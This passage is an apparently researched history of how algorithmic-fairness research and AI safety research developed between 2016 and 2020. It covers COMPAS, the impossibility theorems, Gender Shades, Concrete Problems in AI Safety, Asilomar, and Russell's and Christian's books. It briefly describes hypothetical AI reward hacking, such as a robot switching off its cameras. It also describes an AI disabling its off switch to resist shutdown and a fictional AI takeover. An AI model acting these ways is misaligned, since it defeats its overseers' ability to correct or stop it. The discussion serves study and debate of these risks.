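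Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had posted a more general result a month before Chouldechova's. They did away with the cut-off and considered scores that are themselves probabilities. Their three conditions are as follows:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in either group who get a score of, say, 0.7, about 70% reoffend.
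- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its reoffending rate p. If reoffenders average x and everyone else averages y, then px + (1−p)y = p, which rearranges to (1−p)y = p(1−x). Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, so p must be the same too, unless x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. They also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' reoffending rates are nearly equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so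 it also applies to a panel of human experts who write down probabilities.

### What the papers took from the reporters

These papers are much easier to trace back to journalism than anything in the case of *Superintelligence*. In the first version of her paper, Chouldechova described ProPublica's work as a "widely popularized investigation" that was now part of the national conversation, set out to explain the error rates it reported, and used its data. But she closed by warning against giving up on statistical prediction because of negative headlines, since human judges are often less accurate and may be biased themselves. In the revised paper, Chouldechova (2017) restated the main result in terms of predictive parity, the equal-PPV standard that Northpointe had relied on.

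Kleinberg and colleagues use ProPublica's report as the first of three motivating examples, followed by online advertising and medical tests. In their terms, Angwin's team objected that COMPAS violated the two balance conditions, and COMPAS's defenders answered that it was calibrated. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), by a third group, at Stanford, reaches a conclusion close to Chouldechova's and cites ProPublica's methods page.

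Jon Kleinberg told ProPublica that when he first heard about the COMPAS debate, he hoped to find a way to reduce the false flags without making the score less predictive. "We thought, can we fix it?" he said. He and his co-authors downloaded the reporters' data, found that they couldn't, and then proved why. ProPublica had an interest in printing this account, but Kleinberg was describing his own work, and the paper supports his account.

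A fourth paper that ProPublica grouped with these is weaker evidence. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in October 2016 that a fair classifier should have equal error rates across groups, which is more or less the standard ProPublica had applied. But Hardt had been writing definitions of fairness since 2011 and would probably have arrived at something similar without a news story.

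The research had little effect on the people who used the scores. Northpointe had no comment on the new papers, and Broward County officials said they had not changed how they used COMPAS.

### The data as a test set

ProPublica had put its files online so that others could check the analysis, but researchers soon began using them to test new methods of making algorithms fair. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 558 papers on fairness published between 2014 and June 2021 and found the COMPAS data in 81. Only Adult, an extract from a 1994 American census survey, appeared more often, in 118. A set of German loan records from the 1970s came third, with 35. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) found COMPAS in about one in six of the papers at the field's main conference that used a ready-made dataset.

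The COMPAS files appealed to fairness researchers because they describe a real and consequential decision, record race, and cover groups that reoffend at different rates, so the conflict between definitions of fairness shows up immediately. Once a few well-known papers had used the files, anyone with a new method had a reason to report results on the same data. But the files were never compiled for testing fairness methods, and they turned out to have serious faults.

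The most basic problem with ProPublica's data is that it records arrests, whereas the papers that use it are about crimes. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, some of the racial difference in "reoffending" comes from policing, and an algorithm that looks fair on the data may be unfair to the people in it. Fabris and colleagues add that the release includes names alongside criminal histories and lacks several factors that Northpointe said COMPAS considers.

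ProPublica's data also contained a plain mistake, which Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found by plotting the dates on which defendants had received their scores. The reporters' records stopped two years after 1 April 2014, so the two-year file should have excluded anyone scored after that date. The reporters had removed the people scored later who did not reoffend but kept 998 who did. Dropping those 998 lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, and it also lowers the share of flagged people who reoffended. The headline comparison stays more or less intact, because the false positive rate counts only people who did not reoffend, and Barenstein found that the false negative rate barely changed. The error was in one of the field's favourite datasets for three years before anyone wrote it up.

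*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) also found a problem with the models that researchers train on the COMPAS data, as distinct from Northpointe's own scores. Individual models can have very different error rates for each race, depending on chance in the training process. Averaging over many models reduced the gap between the groups' false positive rates to between 1.8% and 3%. If that is right, some of the unfairness that papers reported and then corrected on this benchmark was noise.

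Michelle Bao and colleagues raised a broader objection in 2021. They argued that treating the COMPAS files as a neutral test bed encourages people to mistake a technical exercise for a finding about criminal justice, and they advised against using the data to demonstrate new methods. Some later papers have done so anyway. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticism but reports results on COMPAS as a "technical comparison", because the earlier method it improves on had used the same data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) also uses COMPAS as its case study.

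ProPublica's release of the COMPAS data shaped the evidence that fairness researchers worked with, but it is less clear that it brought many more researchers into the field. Someone with a new method in 2018 could have tested it on the Adult dataset instead, and quite a few people used both. Laufer and colleagues also note complaints from within the field that it spent too much effort on mathematical definitions of fair outcomes and too little on questions such as how to govern AI. The COMPAS dispute probably encouraged this emphasis on mathematics, because it offered a downloadable dataset and a clear contradiction between definitions of fairness.

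### Weapons of Math Destruction

Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* came out in September 2016, less than four months after "Machine Bias". O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked in finance and then in data science, used the title phrase for models that are opaque, operate at large scale and harm the people they are used to judge. Her cases include teachers who lost their jobs over an unexplained score and applicants rejected for low-paid work because of a personality test. She also discusses scores like COMPAS. The day after ProPublica's article appeared, she called it exciting in *ProPublica report* (2016), a post on her blog mathbabe, and said her forthcoming book covered the same class of models.

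O'Neil already belonged to the field she was reporting on. She had sat on the closing panel of the 2014 workshop, according to her post *FATML and next Saturday's Eric Garner protest* (2014). Her book brought the workshop's concerns to a far larger audience, and it treated hiring, credit, policing and insurance as one problem, which a paper on a single algorithm can't do.

Scholars have cited O'Neil's book thousands of times, but it is hard to name research that depended on it. The first version of Chouldechova's paper appeared the month after the book. Its sixteen references include two to ProPublica and one to another piece of journalism on sentencing, but none to O'Neil's book. This is only one paper, and a reference list from October 2016 wouldn't show a slow influence on students or funders. Still, the difference makes sense, because ProPublica gave researchers a puzzle with numbers,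 while O'Neil gave them a vocabulary and an argument, which they could acknowledge in an opening sentence and not use again.

### From a workshop to a conference

The one-day workshop held in 2014 became a yearly event and led to a conference in February 2018. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, or FAT* (now ACM FAccT), first met for two days at New York University's law school, with 17 peer-reviewed papers, six tutorials and more than 450 people expected. Solon Barocas, one of the two organisers of the 2014 workshop, was general chair. The funders were the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, the MacArthur Foundation, Google, Facebook and the software company H2O.ai. None of them had funded the 2015 safety grants, so by this point the fairness and safety communities had separate meetings and largely separate funders.

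"Machine Bias" may have contributed to the conference's founding, but the announcement doesn't mention it. The announcement credits the success of the original workshop and of several others, on recommender systems, language processing and the auditing of algorithms. The workshop continued alongside the conference, and the call for its fifth meeting, FAT/ML (2018), attributes the growing interest to fears among policymakers, regulators and advocates. ProPublica had certainly added to those fears. However, the organisers had been at work since before the story, and a specialist workshop that keeps growing often turns into a conference. The clearest personal link is Chouldechova, who had been explaining ProPublica's table a year and a half before she shared one of the two best-paper awards in 2018 for a study of software that helps staff screen calls about child abuse.

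### Gender Shades

In the next famous case, the research came before the journalism. Joy Buolamwini, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, published *Gender Shades* in the proceedings of the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (PMLR, 2018). They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++, that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. Existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so they assembled 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and graded each by skin tone. The programs had error rates of at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and about 21% to 35% for darker-skinned women.

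*The New York Times* reported the findings on 9 February 2018, two weeks before the conference, under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". Much other coverage followed. In August, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test and added two companies. They published the results as *Actionable Auditing* in 2019.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
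|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first study had improved a great deal in little more than a year, while Amazon and Kairos were still making errors at about the rate the first three had made before they were named. This is unusually good evidence because it includes something like a comparison group. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving from an even worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the test used, which would have helped them do well on it. The audit can't separate the effect of the press from that of the paper, since the researchers had sent the companies their results before publication. It does support the narrower claim that the companies made a specific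 repair after being publicly named with an error rate attached. Broward County, by contrast, left COMPAS unchanged, perhaps because more varied training photographs can fix a face classifier, but no amount of data can remove the constraint described by Chouldechova's identity.

*Gender Shades* also influenced research, and Laufer and colleagues found it to be the most-cited work in the cluster of papers on bias in computer vision. It doesn't fit neatly into either of the two communities. A program that fails on faces unlike those in its training data lacks robustness by any ordinary definition, and Fabris and colleagues observe that research on face data mostly treats fairness as robustness across groups of people, with little attention to who benefits or suffers from the result. The study could have gone to a conference on reliable machine learning, but it went to the fairness conference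 because of who the failures affected.

### What was already under way

Fairness research was growing before ProPublica requested any records. The announcement of the 2014 workshop, available on the NeurIPS site, asks whether there are practical ways to test existing classifiers for compliance with a policy, which is roughly what ProPublica later did. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) traces worries about statistical prediction in criminal justice back to 1987. The Associated Press, the Marshall Project and FiveThirtyEight had all covered risk scores in 2015.

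Even ProPublica's central finding had a precedent. Its reporters based their table of errors on a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, who had examined how a rival to COMPAS performed on 532 men in a work-release programme. The rival score wrongly classed 42.7% of the African American men as high risk, against 27.7% of the white men. Although Whiteacre's method and results were much like ProPublica's, no burst of theorems about fairness followed his study.

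Two things had changed by 2016. ProPublica's version was famous and came with data on thousands of people, and a community of computer scientists and statisticians now wanted this kind of problem. Both were probably necessary. "Machine Bias" would have been a strong piece of reporting about courts even if that community had not existed. Someone working on definitions of fairness would probably have noticed the conflict between them without the article, since the algebra is not difficult, but it is unlikely that several groups would have noticed it independently within a few months, all with the same Florida county in mind.

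The general boom in AI can't explain that coincidence either. COMPAS was a questionnaire with a scoring formula, made by a company founded in 1989, and it didn't rely on deep learning. The impossibility theorems are the best-documented example of popular writing influencing research up to 2018. But for the field as a whole, ProPublica's investigation seems to have added to growth that was already under way.

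### No mention of catastrophe

"Machine Bias" does not discuss catastrophic risk. ProPublica's reporters wrote about an algorithm, a formula and a piece of software, and the harm they described was a longer sentence or a night in jail. Chouldechova's paper, the paper by Kleinberg and colleagues, and the announcement of the 2018 conference don't discuss catastrophic risk either. O'Neil's title plays on weapons of mass destruction, but the people harmed in her book are job applicants and borrowers.

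These writers did not discuss superintelligence, just as Bostrom had left discrimination out of *Superintelligence*. Neither omission was presented as an argument against the other concern, and none of these writers claimed that fears about future machines distract from present harms. A ProPublica reader in 2016 would have had little reason to connect a Florida risk score with the grants Elon Musk had funded a year earlier. It was 2020 before a book, Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, covered the COMPAS dispute together with concerns about future machines, and by then the separation had become a habit. When Laufer and colleagues asked people from the conference which values it should adopt beyond fairness, accountability and transparency, one suggestion was "safety".

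## How AI safety was recast as engineering and criticised as a distraction, 2016 to 2017

In May 2016, people who studied risk scores and people who worried about superintelligence still said little about each other, but that changed within weeks. On 22 June Google announced a research paper on accidents in AI systems, and three days later *The New York Times* published an essay on racism and sexism in algorithms. Both were written out of dissatisfaction with the story then common in the press, in which a machine becomes brilliant and destroys its makers, but they offered quite different replacements for it.

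### Crawford's essay

Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of data and machine learning at Microsoft Research, opened *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* in *The New York Times* (2016) with the warnings of Musk and Bostrom. She wrote that these had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences, and that the hand-wringing was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her examples included software that learns from photographs of mostly white people and then struggles to recognise anyone else, and ProPublica's findings about COMPAS from the month before. She thought nobody could explain the skewed scores because the vendor kept its formula secret. That autumn, Chouldechova showed that even a published formula would usually produce the same kind of gap if it had equal precision for Black and white defendants, so secrecy wasn't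 the main problem.

In her closing lines, which the blog Boing Boing reprinted, Crawford observed that the loudest voices warning about superintelligence were affluent white men, who perhaps had nothing worse to fear than an artificial "apex predator". She wrote that "the threats are here" for people who already suffered discrimination.

This is an early public form of the distraction argument, though not the first. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos had written in a 2015 book for general readers that the real problem with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, meaning that the danger is remote. Crawford added that this fear harms people, mostly those who don't share it.

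The claim is only half right about money. The Future of Life Institute's 37 grants included nothing on fairness, as she might have expected, but there is no sign that Musk would otherwise have paid for fairness research. The claim is more plausible about newspaper space and politicians' time, which are limited. Her remark about affluent white men could explain why a fear gets more attention than it deserves, but it can't show that the fear is mistaken. The blog post *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017) made the same objection to a later essay by another writer, which sorted futurists partly by race and sex and, according to the post, never argued about the future itself.

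### The comment in Nature

In October, Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, developed the argument in a *Nature* article, *There is a blind spot in AI research*. They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI that summer, and came away struck that hospitals and courts already used AI systems although there was no agreed method for measuring the lasting effects on people.

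Crawford and Calo described three usual responses to such worries, which they considered valuable but insufficient even together. Companies "deploy and comply", as Google did in 2015 when it adjusted its photo software after the program labelled a Black couple as gorillas. Designers ask likely users about their values, but usually assume that the system will be built. Commentators propose thought experiments, among which Crawford and Calo included superintelligence, citing Bostrom's book, and the driverless car that must choose whom to kill. They objected that the car puzzle gives little help with larger questions, such as how safe the car should be before it is allowed on the road, or whether the money should go to public transport instead.

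Crawford and Calo's own proposal, "social-systems analysis", would trace a system's effects on everyone involved, from conception to regulation. In one of their examples, a program predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well, except that it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so the records used to train the program rarely listed them as needing further care. A social-systems analysis would examine both the program and the hospital guidelines and insurance rules that shaped those records.

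According to the line above Crawford and Calo's article, fears about the future "are distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". In the text, Crawford and Calo make the weaker claim that hypothetical cases have dominated *public* debate. They also note that many researchers who reject the idea of a singularity still support putting barely tested systems into social institutions, so a preoccupation with superintelligence can't explain why those researchers neglected social effects.

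Other people who followed the workshops give a similar impression. In *Transcript*, a podcast transcript for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) recalled watching all four and repeatedly hearing researchers insist that the talks should cover only short-term issues. Her employer had an interest in that complaint. But *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, by someone who attended the third workshop looking for material on controlling superintelligence, includes a warning that the notes overstate how common the subject was there. If superintelligence was distracting researchers in 2016, it was not doing so at these workshops. Experimenters did not study whether it distracted the public until years later.

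### Five ways for a cleaning robot to fail

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, discussed accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The goal covers one task and ignores everything else | Knocks over a vase because that is faster |
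| Reward hacking | The system finds a cheap way to score well | Switches off its cameras so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Asking people every time costs too much | Has to guess which stray objects someone wants to keep |
| Safe exploration | An experiment does lasting damage | Tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Uses harsh factory chemicals in an office |

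In the first two cases, the designer has written down the wrong goal. In the third, the designer knows the right goal but lacks the resources to check the system against it often enough. In the last two, the goal is right but the system learns badly or from too little data.

Preventing side effects in general is harder than protecting one vase. A designer could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. The designer could instead penalise any change to the office since the robot started, but the robot would then try to stop people from changing the office too. A third option is to compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

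Distributional shift has the most developed mathematics. One remedy weights each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀(x) is how common an input x is in the training data and p*(x) is how common it is in use. If accented speakers make up 5% of the recordings used to train a speech recogniser but 30% of its customers, each accented recording counts six times (0.30/0.05) and every other recording counts about 0.74 times (0.70/0.95). The method assumes that a given sound stands for the same words in both settings, which nobody can check without labelled recordings from the customers. It also fails if the training data has no accented speakers, because no weight can make up for missing examples. Amodei and colleagues therefore also wanted systems that recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask for help or act cautiously.

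That is close to what went wrong in the fairness cases. In Conn's podcast, Amodei explained the gorilla labels as distributional shift, since the software had been trained mostly on white faces and should have detected that the input was unfamiliar. Crawford and Calo had used the same mistake to show how companies fix problems only after a scandal. Both descriptions are accurate, but Amodei wanted to know why the classifier was so confident, while Crawford and Calo wanted to know why a company could test it on the public. The asthma error would also fit the robot paper, as a bad decision from poorly chosen training data, so the problems themselves didn't require two separate fields.

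### Where the paper put fairness

Amodei and colleagues say in their introduction that they "strongly support" work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, then turn to accidents as another class of problem. Near the end, they list fairness under "Related Problems in Safety", along with privacy, security, abuse (using AI to attack or harm people), transparency and policy. The fairness entry consists of one question, "How can we make sure ML systems don't discriminate?", and six references, including Dwork and colleagues' paper. Amodei and colleagues call research on the listed topics urgent and expect it to overlap fruitfully with their own.

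So the paper counts fairness as part of safety in a loose sense but leaves it out of the five problems. Later work mostly adopted those five. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) uses them as its framework for evolutionary computation, which the original paper had barely considered. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark and, rather oddly, uses its list to describe a field that "focuses on long-term risks" from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still introduces AI safety with the cleaning robot, though it adds that a 2022 survey widened "safety" to include monitoring and systemic effects.

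"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) gave robustness a fixed place in the public definition of AI safety. The 2015 open letter already had "robust" in its title, and several of Musk's grants had paid for work on robustness. But after 2016, anyone who defined the field by the paper's five problems included a fault that ordinary speech recognisers had, and left out discrimination unless it resulted from one of the five.

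### Whether the paper was a reply to the press

The introduction to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an example of public discussion that dwells on extreme scenarios, then says that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". It supports this by citing Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, who had both written critical responses to the book. Olah (2016) made the same complaint in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which announced the paper on Google's research blog. The post said that the risks had received plenty of public attention, but that most discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative".

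The problems came mostly from other sources. Amodei told Conn's listeners that he had become interested in them while working on speech recognisers, which did very well on clean recordings of American speakers and terribly on accents and background noise. He found useful research on such failures, but it was scattered, and much of it predated recent advances in neural networks. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted problems he could test. He didn't think they were wrong, and said that side effects or reward hacking in a machine more powerful than people would lead to some of Bostrom's scenarios.

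Some of Musk's money also helped to pay for the paper. According to the acknowledgements, a Future of Life Institute grant supported Paul Christiano, one of the authors. If *Superintelligence* made Musk's gift more likely, the book contributed a little to a paper deliberately written in a very different tone. However, Christiano had already been writing about AI control on a blog and might well have worked on the paper without the grant.

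"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is an example of what Gieryn called boundary-work. It lists Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes under "Futurist Community", describes MIRI's work as more philosophical, and presents its own approach as empirical and practical. But its acknowledgements thank Daniel Dewey, Holden Karnofsky and several other people close to those institutes. Amodei and colleagues were changing how safety research looked to other engineers without breaking with the people who had started it.

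Presenting AI safety as engineering worked. MIT Technology Review reported that Google was trying to find "a middle way". Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, had complained that talk of AI's dangers was too vague to be useful, but the magazine quoted him as saying, "It's the right people asking the right questions." Amodei had expected more alarmist headlines and was surprised by how well reporters understood the paper.

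### Asilomar and Life 3.0

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, with Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy among the sponsors. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director went, put attendance at 150. Critics attended too, according to the programme and guest list in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017). Crawford and Calo sat on a panel about law with Sam Altman, the morning after Bostrom and Musk had discussed superintelligence. Yudkowsky, Amodei and Christiano attended, as did Meredith Whittaker, Crawford's co-author on a 2016 report about AI's social effects. *Participants & Attendees* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) lists Anthony Romero, head of the American Civil Liberties Union. The guest list includes people who wrote about law and society, but not Barocas, Hardt, Chouldechova or Kleinberg, the best-known researchers on the mathematics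 of fairness.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) consist of 23 short statements: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. They cover privacy, shared prosperity, human dignity and autonomous weapons alongside existential risk and self-improving machines. None of them mentions bias or discrimination. The closest is "Judicial Transparency", under which any system involved in a court's decision should provide an explanation that a competent person can audit. Northpointe could have met that requirement by explaining its scores, which would still have flagged Black defendants who never reoffended more often than white ones.

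The drafting method may be part of the reason. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers kept only statements that at least 90% of participants supported. The same page records disagreements among people who signed. The principle on value alignment covers "highly autonomous" systems, but Francesca Rossi wanted it to cover systems that advise a human decision-maker too, which would have brought a judge's risk score within alignment. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought one of the longer-term principles implied that superhuman AI was imminent. He called that "a distraction" from nearer problems, by which he meant job losses and terrorists with AI rather than racial bias. So by early 2017 people outside AI ethics were also making the distraction argument, and the institute that Musk had funded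 was publishing it.

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, which came out that August, covers a similar range and reprints the principles. One chapter deals with the near future, including software bugs, weapons, jobs and the law. Its passage on "robojudges" mentions evidence that software for predicting reoffending was biased against African Americans, an issue the Asilomar list leaves out. But the book opens with a story about a secret team whose AI makes a fortune and then takes over the world, and much of the rest concerns superintelligence and the distant future. A reader could finish it remembering the takeover clearly but not the discussion of bias.

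Some scholars later worried about this. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020 about the stories people tell about AI. One arts and humanities scholar praised the "wonderful stories" in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books but said that being easy to talk about "doesn't necessarily mean that that's actually where the greatest risk lies". Chubb and colleagues conclude more broadly that stories about superintelligence, while important, may distract from pressing issues. Their interviews are weak evidence for this, because they asked specialists what the public hears and did not measure what the public thinks. The quoted scholar was also talking about the different ways AGI might emerge and cause harm, and may have meant that the greatest risk was a less dramatic route to the same kind of disaster.

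## Human Compatible and The Alignment Problem: one word for fairness and loss of control

Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), and Brian Christian, in *The Alignment Problem* (2020), argued that biased sentencing software and a machine takeover were the same kind of problem. Both held that machines, from existing software to a future superintelligence, do harm when they pursue an assigned goal that differs from what people want. Tegmark had covered both topics in *Life 3.0*, but he didn't argue that they were the same kind of problem.

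### Russell's uncertain machines

Russell co-wrote the leading AI textbook. He meant *Human Compatible* for general readers but hoped it would also lead specialists "to rethink their fundamental assumptions". Alex Turner, who had spent two summers at Russell's research centre, quotes this passage in *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*.

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people specify an objective, and a machine counts as intelligent to the extent that it can be expected to achieve it. Russell objects that almost nobody can write down a complete objective for the real world. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and forgot about his food and his daughter. A fixed objective also gives a machine a reason to stay switched on, which is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Russell applies the thesis to a household robot, since "you can't fetch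 the coffee if you're dead".

Russell proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what those are, and its evidence about them comes ultimately from human behaviour. Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, summarised the mathematics in a newsletter for safety researchers. The simplest case is the "off-switch game". A robot can take an action worth u to its owner, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait and let her decide. If she always chooses correctly, then

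E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0),

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks u might be. The left side is the value of waiting and the right side is the best the robot can do by itself, so waiting is never worse.

Suppose the robot is about to book a hotel. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner would be pleased (+10) and a 40% chance that she would be annoyed (−10). Booking at once is worth 2 on average, but waiting for her decision is worth 6, because she will stop a bad booking and allow a good one. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats booking at once only if e is below 0.4. If the robot were 95% sure she would be pleased, it would defer to her only if she was wrong less than 5% of the time. In this example, the robot accepts correction as long as it thinks its owner is less likely to be mistaken than it is.

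Safety researchers focused their criticism on that condition. Ryan Carey pointed out that an off switch is for when everything else has failed, including the robot's beliefs about its owner, and a robot that is confidently wrong won't wait. Yudkowsky argued that once the robot has learned all it can, its uncertainty runs out, and it behaves like a machine with a fixed objective and may disable the switch. Russell answers that the robot should never assign zero probability to any possible preference. Shah thought the objections were serious only if nobody could give the robot reasonable starting beliefs, but he wasn't sure that Russell's remedy was computationally feasible or could cope with changing preferences.

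### How present harms serve Russell's case

Russell guessed that superintelligence was about eighty years away, according to a passage that Robin Hanson quotes in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias. Russell answered Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars by saying that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. The answer is fair, but an audience may still find it hard to worry about something eighty years away. Russell found more immediate examples in existing systems.

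Russell's main example is social media. A newsfeed algorithm is designed to maximise clicks, and Russell argues that the best way to do this is to change the users. People with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm can more easily find items they will click on. Suppose a moderate user clicks on 30% of items and a more extreme one on 45%. Making the moderate user more extreme would produce 150 extra clicks over the next thousand items, so the objective rewards political extremism even though nobody at the company asked for it.

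However, Russell's argument depends on how the algorithm is trained. In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), a podcast interview for the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Christian explained that social media companies used to predict the chance of a response to each item separately. Some later adopted reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a long series of actions. A system of the first kind may make people more extreme by accident, but its training does not reward it for doing so. Russell's claim is about the second kind, and outsiders had little way of knowing which feeds worked that way in 2019. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called his claim "pretty bold and surprising".

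Many of the other present harms in the book don't fit Russell's diagnosis. Surveillance systems, deepfakes and autonomous weapons can do exactly what their owners want, and he covers them in a chapter on misuse. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, mentions algorithmic bias twice, first among systems that follow their instructions too literally and then among the misuses. Both descriptions can be accurate. A lender may discriminate because its software relies on a bad proxy or because discrimination is profitable.

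Alexander admired how normal Russell made the risk sound, but worried about the method. He thought the press exaggerated deepfakes, biased algorithms and online radicalisation, and that safety advocates who repeated those fears might "cry wolf one too many times". His evidence was uneven. He could cite studies of YouTube that found no radicalising effect, but he also dismissed deepfakes because they had led to nothing worse than some teenagers making pornography, though the people depicted might not have considered that minor. Readers in AI ethics had reason to doubt allies who used present harms to introduce their own concerns but thought those harms were minor.

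Other critics rejected the second half of the argument. David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, reviewed the book for *Nature* and wasn't convinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. Russell imagines a machine that removes acid from the oceans and suffocates humanity in the process, but Leslie struggled to see any intelligence in such a machine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in *The New York Times* that general intelligence can't exist without common sense and social judgment. Both were in effect denying the orthogonality thesis. They may be right about what people usually mean by "intelligent", but a machine could be good enough at chemistry to cause that harm whether or not people would call it intelligent.

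### From bail to moral uncertainty

Christian had already written two popular books about computing when he started full-time work on *The Alignment Problem* in 2016. He described *Superintelligence* and *Weapons of Math Destruction* to Wiblin as two fire alarms, and said he wanted to write about the people who answered them. He told Polhemus (2020), in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*, that he had interviewed about a hundred researchers. He suspected that technical safety and fairness research were "really part of the same project", and about half the people he tried this on agreed. One of them, Dario Amodei, told him that few people appreciated how closely the two were related even at a technical level.

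The first of the book's three parts, "Prophecy", covers systems that learn from examples and retells most of the famous fairness cases, including COMPAS and the gorilla labels. Christian starts with missing data, quoting Moritz Hardt's argument that there is always less data about minorities, so models tend to be worse at predicting them. More data can help with that, but not when the data accurately reflects an unfair world. Software that learns what words mean from billions of examples also learns to associate doctors with men and nurses with women. Engineers can remove the association, but they have to decide which words to remove it from. Bayesian Investor's *The Alignment Problem* (2021), a review by a blogger who worries about superintelligence, highlights two of Christian's examples. The corrected software treated "grandmothered in" and "grandfathered in" as equally natural, and whether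 "rabbi" should have a gender depended on whether the congregation was Orthodox or Reform.

The second part, "Agency", turns from data to rewards. Danish researchers in the 1990s trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination by giving it points for progress. They hadn't taken points away for moving in the wrong direction, so the program rode in circles and scored on half of every lap. In another experiment, Michael Littman and David Ackley let simulated creatures inherit their likes and dislikes. Liking trees helped the creatures survive at first, because trees hid them from predators. But as they got better at getting what they liked, they stopped leaving the trees and starved. In a review named after the book, *The Alignment Problem*, Shah (2020) reprints this story as an example of a problem that safety researchers had worried about for some time.

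The last part, "Normativity", covers ways for machines to work out what people want. People taught a simulated robot to do a backflip in about an hour, just by choosing which of two clips looked more like one. Other researchers designed systems that treat even an explicit reward only as evidence of what the designer wanted. Christian told Wiblin that inferring intent can be delicate. If a driver reaching for a drink knocks the autopilot switch with an elbow, the car should probably ignore the command, but a machine that refuses to switch off is also the standard AI disaster scenario. The book, which began with a bail decision in Florida, ends with subjects close to Russell's second principle, including impact limits and moral uncertainty.

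Christian chose that order on purpose. He called the chapters on bias "an on-ramp" for people who had never thought about AI safety, and said he preferred to persuade readers "by osmosis". This approach didn't work on everyone. Wiblin had prepared questions about the first third of the book, but he was short of time and dropped them, reasoning that his listeners already read about such things in the news.

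### What a bail score and a runaway machine share

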